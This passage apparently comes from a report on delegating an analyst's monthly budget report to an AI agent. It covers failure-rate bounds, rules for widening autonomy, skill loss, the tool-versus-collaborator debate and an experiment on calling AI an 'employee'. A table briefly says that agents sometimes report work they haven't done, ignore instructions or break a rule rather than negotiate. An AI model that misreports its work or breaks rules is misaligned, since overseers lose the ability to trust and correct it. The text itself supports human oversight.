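This assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If the reviewer notices only a share $c$ of them, the bound is $p_{\text{max}}/c$. The last column uses $c = 0.39$ because programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues fixed 39 percent of the hidden defects.

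| Clean runs | Reviewer notices every failure | Notices half | Notices 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 44% | 56% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 12% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The budget report is monthly, so 60 runs take five years. In the break-even example, one report in five contained an error and the review caught three-quarters of those errors. With an agent that unreliable, the review would still find no errors in a year of reports about 14 percent of the time.

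The analyst can build a longer record by having the agent redo old months whose correct figures are known, with the finished reports stored where it can't read them. Two years of old reports provide 24 more runs in a few days. Counting each of the 200 rows as a run wouldn't work, because the rows aren't independent. If the agent misreads the unit that facilities uses, every facilities row will be wrong.

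One failure shouldn't make the analyst abandon the agent. One failure in 60 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 4.9 to 7.7 percent, assuming the reviewer notices every failure. A misspelt department name counts the same in this calculation as a budget that is wrong by a factor of a thousand, so the analyst should count serious errors separately.

### When the record stops applying

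The bound applies only to future runs that resemble the past ones. Three kinds of change weaken it:

- **A model update.** The new model may be better on average but worse at this task, or fail in ways the analyst has not learned to look for. Changes to the harness can have the same effect.
- **A new type of task.** Sixty good budget reports are little evidence that the agent can forecast next year's spending, which requires different judgements and has no ledger total to check against.
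- **A changed data source.** If the accounting system starts exporting refunds as positive numbers, an agent that handled the old format perfectly may add them to spending.

The old record is still some evidence after such a change, especially if the change is small, but the analyst can no longer use the number in the table. They should ask the vendor or their IT department how to check which model the agent is using, and record the model with each report. If nobody can tell them, rerunning one difficult old month before each new report may reveal a change.

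### A rule for widening and narrowing autonomy

The more harm a missed error would do, the more evidence the analyst needs. The break-even example compared an 80-minute review that catches 95 percent of errors with a 40-minute review that catches 75 percent. The table shows how low the failure rate must be for the shorter review to be worthwhile, and how many clean reports under the longer review would bring the upper bound on the failure rate below that level.

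| Loss from a missed error | Shorter review is worthwhile if the failure rate is below | Clean reports needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 37% | 7 |
| 6,000 minutes | 3.4% | 93 |

After a year in which the review finds no errors, the analyst can reasonably shorten it if errors would do little harm. Waiting for 93 monthly reports would take nearly eight years, so if errors would do serious harm, the analyst should keep the longer review or reduce the harm, for example by asking department heads to confirm their figures before spending anything.

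The analyst can apply the same reasoning to each task separately:

1. Start a new task with a full review and narrow permissions.
2. After enough clean runs for that task, loosen one control, such as checking 50 rows instead of 200.
3. After a serious failure, tighten the control that should have caught it, on every task that uses the same step.
4. After a change to the model, task or data, return to the full review and start a new count.
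5. Keep an approval point for any action that is hard to undo, unless the record is long enough to cover the harm a single failure could do.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* suggests fully delegating tasks that agents perform consistently and safely, and keeping human checkpoints for tasks where they are unpredictable. Claude Code users automatically approve more actions as they gain experience, but time spent with an agent justifies this only if it has produced a record of the agent's performance on the task in question.

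### Whether the supervisor is still able to judge

The upper bound on the agent's failure rate also depends on how many failures the analyst notices. If that share falls from 75 to 50 percent, the bound after 60 runs with no failures noticed rises from 6.5 to 9.7 percent, although the agent hasn't changed. The agent's record will also look better, because the analyst finds fewer errors.

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 tasks they had done with generative AI. For each task, participants reported whether they had thought critically and whether AI had made it more or less effort to do so. After the researchers accounted for differences between tasks and users, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people with more confidence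 in themselves reported more.

The survey can't establish that confidence in AI makes people think less. People may grow confident in an AI because they use it for work that needs little thought, and the adjustments may not fully account for this. The survey also didn't test whether the work was worse, and less checking is reasonable when the AI is reliable. The researchers asked about visible signs of critical thinking because people find it hard to observe their own thoughts, but they point out that someone who uses an output unedited may have considered it carefully first. A single survey also can't show whether anyone's skills declined.

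Self-reports can still be useful if people compare themselves with their own usual behaviour. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who felt they had checked more thoroughly than usual had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. The 16 who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught. Comparisons between people were uninformative, as were confidence ratings. An analyst should therefore ask "Did I check this report as carefully as usual?" rather than "Am I confident in it?"

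### Evidence on skill loss

Randomised experiments provide the strongest recent evidence that using AI can reduce people's unaided performance. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, people practised fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then attempted three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent for the others. This first experiment may have screened out more weak participants from the group without AI. In a larger experiment that corrected this, the AI group solved 71 percent and the other group 77 percent.

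The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 percent, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as people without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so existing differences between them may partly explain the gap. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so the result may also mean only that people had practised less or lost the will to persist.

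Studies of professionals and trainees are closer to the analyst's situation but harder to interpret. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers, in which those with AI help showed weaker understanding, code reading and debugging. Because the experiment was about learning a new skill, it isn't evidence that people lose skills they already have.

In the best-known study of experienced professionals, doctors' detection of precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after their clinics introduced AI assistance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections: only 19 doctors took part, the patients seen before and after the introduction differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures didn't fall significantly.

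*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can't separate lost skill from changes in effort, cases or general trends. It proposes introducing a checking tool to teams in random order, so that researchers can compare teams that have used it for different lengths of time. Researchers need to compare how well people decide without AI after using it with how well the same people would have decided had they never used it, which is how *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines skill loss. That paper calls the evidence for skill loss "nascent", so long-term skill loss among office workers is plausible but unproven.

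The analyst can test their own reviewing without waiting for better studies. Every few months, a colleague could add ten errors to a copy of the finished report, including a wrong unit and an invoice under the wrong department, and keep a list of them. If the analyst finds only five, they should assume that they also miss about half of the agent's errors, and double the upper bound on its failure rate. Ten errors give only a rough estimate. The colleague shouldn't announce which month the test will be, because an analyst who knows will probably look harder than usual.

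## The argument over tool and collaborator

How carefully the analyst keeps checking may depend on whether they see the agent as a tool that its user operates or as a collaborator, such as a teammate, colleague or employee. OpenAI's July announcement used the language of collaboration, calling ChatGPT a "partner". Researchers argued over both descriptions decades before such products existed.

They have often argued past one another, because the two labels mix four questions:

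- **Ability:** what can the system do?
- **Manner:** how should it behave towards its user?
- **Obligation:** what does it owe the people it works with, and do they owe it anything?
- **Liability:** who answers for the work if it goes wrong?

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. For example, a calculator is better at arithmetic than any accountant, but nobody would blame it for a false tax return.

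### Symbiosis and augmentation in the 1960s

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) described recording his working hours in 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, through tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs. He once spent several hours converting the results of six experiments into comparable form, then needed a few seconds to see what they meant. An analyst who spends most of 240 minutes collecting and matching figures has much the same problem.

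Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers, similar to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set the goals, form hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work between decisions. He wanted people to think with a computer as they would with "a colleague whose competence supplements your own". He also expected the partnership to be temporary, lasting perhaps 10 years or 500, because machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things.

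Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, set out to improve the whole system made up of a trained person and their equipment, language and methods. In one imagined scene, an architect designs a building on a screen. The computer works out that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do with the design.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) traces the teammate school to Licklider and the tool school to Engelbart, and describes Licklider's partnership as "co-equal". The two men's views were closer than this division suggests. Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and in recognising what is relevant, while Engelbart called the architect's computer a "clerk". Both left the goals and the final judgement to a person. Licklider compared the computer to a colleague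 to describe how closely it would interact with people, and he didn't suggest that it would share the blame for a bad decision.

### Shneiderman and Maes in 1997

By the 1990s, researchers were building software that monitored what people did and offered to help. In *Environments for cooperating agents* (1994), Dix, Finlay and Hassell contrasted interfaces that provide passive tools with interfaces that act as a colleague, and thought each was useful in different contexts. Shneiderman and Maes debated the matter at two conferences in 1997, and a magazine printed excerpts that year as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*.

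Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, act in small reversible steps and see the effect at once. His main argument was that people will take responsibility for a result only if they feel in control of what produced it, and that they feel in control only if they can predict what the software will do. Software that adapts and takes the initiative is harder to predict, so he concluded that it makes people less likely to take responsibility for the result.

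He also argued that people notice patterns that no programmer would think to look for. When his group plotted the cases of 4,700 young offenders, they saw odd lines and first took them for a bug. The lines turned out to come from drug raids, after which everyone arrested entered the system on the same day with the same charge.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, which know a user's preferences, take the initiative, run for long periods and adapt. Her premise was that people's attention is limited. Computers had come to provide access to a vast, changing network, their users had less training than before, and the number of tasks kept growing. Overloaded people delegate, and a better interface doesn't remove the overload. Maes said she wouldn't repair her car's engine even with a perfect interface for doing so.

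Her laboratory had built agents that bought and sold second-hand goods. A seller could tell one to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, sell it within two months and wait until near the deadline to lower the price. These instructions already made a good assignment because they included a goal, a limit and a deadline.

The debate covered several objections that people still raise about agents:

| Objection | Maes's reply | The budget report |
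|---|---|---|
| Users give up control | They give up control of the details, and must be able to take over when they want | A fair reply if the analyst can see what the agent is doing and stop it |
| Users lose skills | She doesn't need to learn car repair as long as a mechanic is available | Weaker here, because a driver can tell whether a car runs, while the analyst needs skill to tell whether a total is right |
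| Agents make mistakes | Use them where mistakes are cheap, such as suggesting web pages | Covers a draft of the covering note, but not a budget that a department will spend |
| People will blame the computer | People should take responsibility for their agents, as for any software | The department heads will still write to the analyst |

Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt out of the user's sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature, if what the user sees stays predictable. Maes, in turn, said that agents complement well-designed interfaces and agreed that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible. She thought they disagreed largely because Shneiderman studied professionals working with orderly data, while she studied untrained people on the web. The analyst is a professional with some data in a disorderly mailbox, so both arguments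 apply.

Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent, became an example of shared responsibility. Someone used it to photograph the debate, but it focused on the poster behind the speakers, and almost all the pictures were unusable. Shneiderman took part of the blame for giving poor instructions and suggested that the photographer and perhaps the manufacturer might take the rest, but he did not blame the camera.

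Shneiderman's view that natural-language interfaces were a commercial failure is out of date, now that office workers brief agents in ordinary sentences. He also complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision as a topic, and that criticism has held up much better.

### Mixed initiative

In 1999, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed letting either the person or the software take the initiative, depending on the likely benefits and drawbacks. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* illustrated this with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped schedule meetings. LookOut used a classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, to estimate how likely the user was to want an appointment. It used that estimate to decide whether to wait, ask or act.

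The choice rests on expected utility, which is the value of each possible result weighted by its probability. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants an action. If they do, acting is better than waiting by some gain $g$. If they don't, acting is worse than waiting by some loss $h$. Acting is better on average when

$$pg > (1-p)h, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

Suppose the budget agent could draft the covering email or send the finished report, and either would save the analyst 2 minutes if wanted. Deleting an unwanted draft takes 1 minute, while sending an unwanted report leads to 600 minutes of corrections and apologies. If the agent can't ask first, it should draft the email if $p$, the probability that the analyst wants the action, is above 33 percent, and send the report only if $p$ is above 99.7 percent.

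Asking is worthwhile if the answer is likely to change what the agent does. If a question takes half a minute and the analyst always answers it correctly, the best choices are:

| Action | Wait if $p$ is | Ask if $p$ is | Act without asking if $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the covering email | Below 25% | 25 to 50% | Above 50% |
| Send the report | Below 25% | 25 to 99.9% | Above 99.9% |

The agent will almost never be 99.9 percent sure, so an approval point before sending makes sense under either framing.

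LookOut could present itself through ordinary dialog boxes or as a talking cartoon character. Horvitz wanted it to behave like a courteous butler, who makes a suggestion and withdraws if the user is busy. The same system could therefore look like a tool or an assistant, which shows that a system's manner can be separate from its abilities. Horvitz's 12 principles also combine ideas from both schools, including easy ways to start and stop the automation, as Shneiderman would want, and a memory of recent interactions, as in Maes's agents. When LookOut could not determine the day, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user.

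The weakness of this approach is that it depends on a good estimate of what the user wants. LookOut had to recognise only one kind of goal, but an office agent makes many different choices and, as Huang and colleagues found, rarely asks about missing constraints. A wrongly confident agent will skip the question, so the software should require approval before serious actions, whatever the agent's estimate.

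### What a team player has to do

The best-developed case for calling an agent a "teammate" comes from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), which starts from how people coordinate and lists the duties of a team member. Members enter what the paper calls a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. They must be able to predict and redirect one another. They must also maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share, and signal if they intend to drop out.

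The paper derives ten requirements for automation from this. The right-hand column below is a rough assessment of current agents, based on the failures and tests described earlier.

| Requirement | The budget report | Agents in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the Basic Compact | The agent reports that it can't open the ledger | Can do so, but sometimes report work they haven't done |
| Model other people's intentions and difficulties | It realises that the analyst is waiting for a late budget | Partly, from files and messages |
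| Be predictable | It treats conflicting budgets the same way every month | Unreliable, especially after a model update |
| Be directable | It changes sources when told to | Usually, though they may ignore an instruction |
| Show status and intentions | It shows its plan and the sources it has opened | Yes, but someone has to look |
| Interpret signals | It takes "are you sure?" as a question about the total | Often, but they may give way too easily |
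| Negotiate goals | It explains that the report can't be both complete and ready by noon | Can do so, but may break a rule instead |
| Treat plans as open to revision | It changes the plan when a department closes | Yes |
| Help manage attention | It flags the conflicting budgets but not every routine match | Partly |
| Keep coordination costs down | Briefing and checking it take less time than it saves | Depends on the task |

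Agents have made the most progress on the requirements that depend on language and planning. Predictability is harder, and Klein and colleagues warned that making agents more adaptable might make them less predictable. Their warning is close to Shneiderman's objection, although they wanted automation to work as part of a team.

The paper also gives a reason to distrust the almost invisible agents that Shneiderman and Maes had praised. When ice builds up on one wing, an aircraft's automation can compensate without alerting the crew, who may learn of the problem only when the automation is near its limit and then take over too late. The budget agent could similarly use September's figures whenever a connection fails, without alerting anyone. The report would look normal until the figures were noticeably out of date.

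Klein and colleagues thought that agents might, at best, one day be team members in the way "a young child or a novice" can be. Someone who prefers the word "tool" could accept nearly all ten of their requirements, because a system that is predictable, visible and easy to redirect is also a better tool.

### The case for calling it a teammate

In *Machines as teammates* (2020), Seeber, Bittner and colleagues imagined a more capable machine teammate that would debate claims using evidence, propose solutions to unstructured problems and take part in decisions. They asked 65 collaboration researchers what the field would need to find out about such machines. The researchers responded with 819 questions, which a smaller group organised into three design areas and 17 "dualities", effects that could be either beneficial or harmful.

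Before answering, respondents read a story about a hurricane in which an AI named Kate argues for sending a repair robot to a clinic instead of a bridge. They were therefore asked to assume that machine teammates would exist and consider the consequences. The survey is useful as a list of questions, but it can't show that "teammate" is the right description. Even in the story, one of the humans, rather than Kate, finds a way to repair both the clinic and the bridge.

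McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviews the tool and teammate schools and finds the teammate metaphor compelling. Three arguments in the review don't depend on machines being like people:

- **Experience of teamwork.** People have worked in teams for roughly 200,000 years, so software with the same team skills should be easier to work with. This is an argument about manner, and it supports giving an agent those skills whatever anyone calls it.
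- **Useful questions.** Research on human teams suggests what to examine, such as how members build trust or signal their intentions. But researchers can borrow these questions without telling office workers that the software is a colleague.
- **Human habit.** People readily attribute minds and intentions to machines, and are polite even to simple computer interfaces. McCarthy concludes that designers should expect users to see AI systems as teammates. The same habit could equally be a reason to counteract that impression, if it leads people to check less.

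Some supporters compare AI with working animals. A search dog finds people that its handler can't, though it is unlike a human colleague in most other ways. The comparison answers the objection that a teammate must have human abilities. It also leaves liability with the human, as the tool school wants, because people hold the handler responsible for what the dog does.

One compromise is that AI can be both tool and collaborator. In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) describe a dual role of "assistive tool + collaborative teammate", but insist that a human must make the ultimate decisions. Their "teammate" role gives the machine more abilities but not equal authority.

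### The case against

The earliest modern objection was mainly about ability. According to McCarthy's review, Groom and Nass argued in 2007 that machines couldn't be teammates because they lacked robust mental models and had little self-awareness. Groom and Nass expected teammates to share mental models and a common goal, put the group's needs before their own, see their dependence on one another as a good thing, know and fulfil their roles, and trust each other.

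Supporters of the teammate view reply that machines may acquire whatever they lack. This is persuasive for some items on the list, since an agent with a good assignment can represent the goal, keep to a role and explain how the parts of a task fit together. But better planning doesn't give an agent needs of its own or anything to lose. Putting the group's needs first means little if the agent has no needs to set aside, and trust, as Lee and See define it, requires having something to lose.

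Shneiderman later made a broader case for "supertools", which combine high levels of automation and human control. Older scales of automation treat the two as a trade-off, but Shneiderman puts them on separate axes. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure while the photographer decides what to photograph. In McCarthy's account, the user of a supertool should "preview first, select and initiate, then manage execution". Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" partly because it encourages designers to imitate people instead of using what computers do best, and partly because it obscures human responsibility.

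Critics reply that this confuses being a teammate *of* humans with being *like* a human teammate. They also consider cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots too simple to test the theory. For agents, the second criticism is more serious. The budget report fits Shneiderman's sequence, because the analyst can read the plan, approve it and then watch the run. But a photographer can see at once that a picture is blurred, whereas the analyst can't tell from the report that the agent never opened an email. With an agent, high automation and high control are compatible only if someone spends time inspecting its work.

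Sarkar (2023) adds an argument about credit in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*. To collaborate is to labour together, but much of the labour an AI contributes comes from people who labelled its training data, often for very low pay. Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour for work on the filters that ChatGPT uses to block toxic text, and many said the job had caused lasting mental harm. Sarkar argues that crediting the machine hides these workers, and points out that nobody speaks of "carpenter-hammer collaboration". Sarkar therefore prefers to call AI a tool or an instrument.

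The facts about labelling are a good reason to credit and pay the workers, but a weaker reason to call AI a tool. In Sarkar's account, the ordinary tool model has only two parties, the toolmaker and the user, so calling an AI system a tool may hide the labellers just as much. Sarkar partly allows for this by describing human-AI collaboration as human collaboration in disguise, and accepts that new terminology won't solve every problem. Sarkar acknowledges that the collaboration metaphor began as a well-intentioned alternative to the idea that AI would replace people.

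Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to calling AI systems collaborators because, they argue, collaborators must have similar standing, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. An AI system may choose how to pursue a goal, but the goal comes from people whose interests may differ from the user's. At work, the system will usually belong to the employer.

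Employees also pursue goals set by their employers, and people of very unequal rank often collaborate, but an employee has interests and values that the employer didn't design, and can resign. An agent can refuse a request, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused the inflated coffee trades, but that tendency comes largely from its developer's training. The argument is therefore strongest as a warning about whose interests an agent serves. For example, if the analyst's employer configures a friendly "teammate" to report how long each person takes over approvals, the agent is also being used to monitor staff.

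### Which objections have survived

Several older objections are much weaker now that agents can plan, remember and ask questions. In Licklider's day, a program halted if it met a case its programmer hadn't foreseen. Groom and Nass could point to machines' poor models of their tasks. Sarkar argued that language models, trained only on text, couldn't connect words with the things they refer to, but expected this to change. Many models now work with images and operate software, which weakens the argument, though it doesn't settle what they understand.

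Three differences remain, and none of them depends on how well the agent does its job.

**The agent has no liability.** It has no money to pay damages and no professional licence to lose. A contract could transfer some liability from the analyst's employer to the vendor, but a person or an organisation would still bear it.

**The agent has no ordinary stake in the result.** As noted in the discussion of the principal-agent problem, it has no career to lose. Training may make it careful, but the analyst can't assume it has a colleague's reasons to take care when nobody is checking its work.

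**Other people set the agent's goals.** The vendor trains it, the employer configures it and the analyst gives it a task. These influences can conflict without the analyst knowing. The vendor can also change the training in an update, which can alter many agents at once. Human colleagues change their minds too, but rarely all at the same time.

What people owe an agent is a separate question. It depends on whether the agent has interests that matter for its own sake, which neither good planning nor a friendly manner can prove. The analyst can be polite to the agent without believing it has such interests.

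| Question | What has changed | What still favours "tool" | What still favours "collaborator" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Agents plan, retain information and work from ordinary language | They remain unpredictable in ways that people find hard to anticipate | They make choices that no hammer or spreadsheet makes |
| Manner | Conversation works, and agents can ask useful questions | A human manner may suggest judgement or concern that isn't there | Signalling, negotiating and asking help people coordinate |
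| Obligation | Little | The agent has no ordinary stake, and others design its goals | People may still owe something to those whose work trained it |
| Liability | Little | A person or organisation answers for the work | Almost nothing |

Neither word fits every row. "Tool" describes liability correctly but suggests something that acts only when its user moves it, so the analyst could underestimate how many choices the agent makes. "Collaborator" describes those choices better but wrongly suggests that responsibility is shared.

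### Delegation without a metaphor

Baird and Maruping (2021), in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use*, offer a way to describe the relationship without calling the system a tool or a collaborator. They argue that research on information systems (IS) has traditionally treated these systems as passive tools. "Agentic" systems can start work themselves and take on tasks with unclear requirements. Baird and Maruping therefore treat delegation as the basic relationship and define it as the transfer of rights and responsibilities for a task.

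Delegation depends on what each party can do and has available, what it prefers, and what role it has. Baird and Maruping identify three mechanisms by which it happens:

| Mechanism | What it involves | The budget report |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | Judging whether to delegate, and to whom | The analyst compares the expected cost of delegating with 240 minutes of work |
| Distribution | Dividing rights and responsibilities | The agent may read budget messages and fill in rows, and the analyst keeps the right to send the report |
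| Coordination | Managing the work after the division | The agent reports conflicting budgets, and the analyst checks the result |

The theory also covers agents delegating part of a task to a person, as when an agent returns a disputed row to the analyst or asks the analyst to obtain a missing budget. This worked better than the reverse in the image-classification experiment by Fügener and colleagues. It is hard to describe an agent that does this as a tool, because tools don't normally assign work to their users. "Collaborator" fits more easily, but it also implies fellowship and equality, which the arrangement doesn't need.

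The theory's weak point is the word "responsibility", which can mean either having a task or answering for its results. An agent can have the task of filling in 200 rows, but it can't answer to a department that overspends. A firm that uses the theory should list the tasks it gives the agent and name the person who answers for each one.

The joint-activity school, which McCarthy's review traces to the 1980s, also avoids the choice, by studying how people and machines perform together and whether the combination does better than either alone. For the budget report, the relevant measures would be the total time spent and the number of errors that reach department heads, whether the agent is called a tool or a collaborator. But a good combined score could hide a poor division of work, for example if the analyst were catching errors late at night that the agent should never have made.

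Tong goes further by proposing to treat AI as an internal part of a person's own thinking, so that the two form a single agency. This suits a program that responds instantly while someone works, but is much less suitable for an agent that works alone in a mailbox for an hour. The analyst can review the agent's work because the two are separate. An analyst who experienced the agent's conclusions as their own would have less reason to check where they came from.

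None of these theories determines which word should appear on the analyst's screen. Tong expects developers who think they are building a tool to prioritise human control, and those who think they are building a partner to favour autonomy and fluent conversation. Philosophical argument can't establish whether users respond to the words in a similar way, so researchers have to test this by giving people the same system under different names and measuring how carefully they check its work.

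## What the labels "tool" and "colleague" do to oversight and results

The best evidence on whether a label changes how carefully people check work comes from one experiment with managers. Calling an AI system an employee made no clear difference across the whole group. But managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts caught fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", and they more often asked someone else to review it.

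### An experiment with 813 managers

For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance. Wiles is at Boston University, and the other authors work for the consultancy BCG. Thirty-one percent of the managers said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart.

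The researchers use "AI employee" to mean an agent that an organisation has given a standard role, with its own tasks, data access or authority to act. It often uses the same technology as an agent that one person operates.

About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment. They had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budget documents. The documents were the same in every group, and only the account of who had drafted them varied:

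| Group | What finance managers read |
|---|---|
| AI tool | You drafted the budgets with an AI tool that you recently started using |
| AI employee | ALEX-3, your AI employee, drafted them. It joined your team six months ago as a direct report and is on the department's organisation chart |
| Human employee | Alex, your employee, drafted them. Alex also joined six months ago as a direct report and is on the chart |

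After excluding 44 people who failed an attention check, the researchers analysed 813 managers. They measured accuracy with an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of the planted errors that a manager caught) with precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A manager who flags every line will catch all the errors but still score badly, because most of the flags will be wrong.

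The researchers also asked whether the managers wanted someone else to review the documents. Almost everyone did when they had nothing to lose by asking (98 percent of the comparison group), so a second version of the question put tickets at stake. Managers who requested another review won three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more. Under these rules, 45 percent requested one. Finally, the managers divided 100 percentage points of accountability among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

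### What the label changed, and for whom

The AI employee label had no statistically significant average effect on any of the main outcomes. The F1 score, on a 100-point scale, was 0.3 points lower than with the tool label. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 4 points lower to 3 points higher, so a large average effect is unlikely.

The results were different for managers whose organisations list AI agents on a chart. The table adds the effects estimated in the March 2026 draft to this subgroup's averages under the tool label.

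| Managers at organisations with AI agents on a chart | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1, out of 100) | 44 | 37 | 49 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| Requested another review when it could cost them | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Accountability assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% | 57% |
| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% | About 0% |

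The last two columns differ, so the managers weren't simply treating ALEX-3 like any other subordinate. They checked the supposed human's work at least as carefully as the tool's. In an interview with Dunham (2026) for *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles suggested that managers see a tool's mistakes as their own but an AI employee's work as "already not my job". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what managers were thinking.

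The subgroup is small. If it made up 23 percent of the analysed sample, it had about 190 people, or roughly 60 per label. The label's effects on accuracy and on requests for review differed significantly between this subgroup and the other managers. The evidence for the shifts in accountability is weaker, since they were significant only at the 10 percent level.

### Why reports give 16, 17 or 18 percent

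The paper has changed since March. The July 1 version that Dunham describes, subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, still reported a 16 percent fall in error detection. By late November the subtitle was *Evidence on Delegation and Accountability*, and Heil, in a blog post also called *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, puts the latest fall at 17 percent. The increase in requests for review is still 22 percentage points, or 44 percent.

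*Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues), an article for managers by three of the researchers and another BCG colleague, gives the figure as 18 percent. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) repeats it. Neither explains why this differs from the 16 percent in the March draft, but the two figures probably describe different measures. The 16 percent is the fall in the F1 score, from 44 to 37, although the draft's abstract calls it error catching. The share of errors caught fell from 37 to 30 percent, a drop of about 19 percent, and a small change in the analysis could make that 17 or 18.

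More importantly, O'Donnell presents the figure as if it applied to all managers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, also leaves out the subgroup, and reports that the AI employee label made people more worried about losing their jobs. The March draft found no such effect in the experiment, only a correlation in the survey, where managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate or employee tended to worry more.

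### What the organisation chart can't prove

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the differences between the columns for the subgroup are evidence that the label caused them. But they couldn't randomise which organisations put AI agents on a chart. Those that had done so differed in many other ways:

| Share of managers | No AI agent on a chart | AI agent on a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Work at an organisation with more than 10,000 people | 17% | 31% |
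| Are managers rather than directors or executives | 30% | 43% |
| Have a direct manager who encourages AI use | 53% | 71% |
| Say the organisation presents AI as a teammate | 24% | 51% |
| Say the organisation presents AI as a tool | 56% | 76% |

The last two rows show that many organisations use both labels at once.

Wiles and colleagues think a chart makes the idea of an AI employee credible enough for managers to act on. Other explanations also fit. Managers at these organisations may have learned to check agents less because the ones they worked with rarely made mistakes, or the organisations may have had looser review habits before they adopted any agents. The researchers found that none of daily AI use, working in the technology industry or working at a large firm produced the same pattern. This makes those three explanations less likely, but differences that nobody measured could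 still account for the result.

So the experiment doesn't show what will happen if a company adds an agent to its organisation chart or removes one. To find out, a company would have to list agents in randomly chosen departments and compare how well people in those departments and the others review the same work. Heil also points out that the researchers had not preregistered this subgroup as their main comparison. The public summary of the trial, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard et al., 2026), lists error detection, requests for review and attitudes among the trial's aims but doesn't mention organisation charts. A subgroup effect found in a trial with no average effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on its size.

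The groups differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group had supposedly made the drafts themselves with software they had just started using, while ALEX-3 had a name, a supervisor and six months on the team. Any of these differences could have affected how carefully people checked the drafts. Tenure alone is an unlikely explanation, because the human employee had also been there for six months.

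### Whether passing the work on is a failure

O'Donnell and Rogelberg treat the extra requests for review as a drawback, and they do take up someone else's time. But managers in the subgroup caught well under half of the errors on average, so many of them were right to ask for help. Managers' decisions about whether to request another review matched their performance about 17 percentage points more often under the AI employee label than under the tool label.

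Nobody carried out the second reviews, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors would have remained after them. That number seems to depend on the second reviewer, according to a rough calculation that starts with 100 planted errors and assumes that managers who ask for help have missed as many as those who don't.

| | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the manager | 37 | 30 |
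| Missed, but sent to a second reviewer | 32 | 50 |
| Caught by a second reviewer who finds 37% | 12 | 19 |
| Total caught | 49 | 49 |

With second reviewers this good, the AI employee label would lead to 22 extra reviews for every 100 managers but leave the same number of errors. If the second reviewers also learned that an AI employee had done the work, and they found only 30 percent of the remaining errors, that label would leave a total of 45 errors.

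Twenty minutes for five documents is also less time than most people would take to approve a real budget. The analyst's 40-minute review of a single report should catch a larger share of the errors, whether the agent is called a tool or a colleague.

### Evidence for working with AI as a partner

Several experiments with "teammate" or "collaborating" in their titles report good results. They test what happens when people use AI, or how much of the work it does. None tests the same system under two labels, so they don't conflict with the findings on labels.

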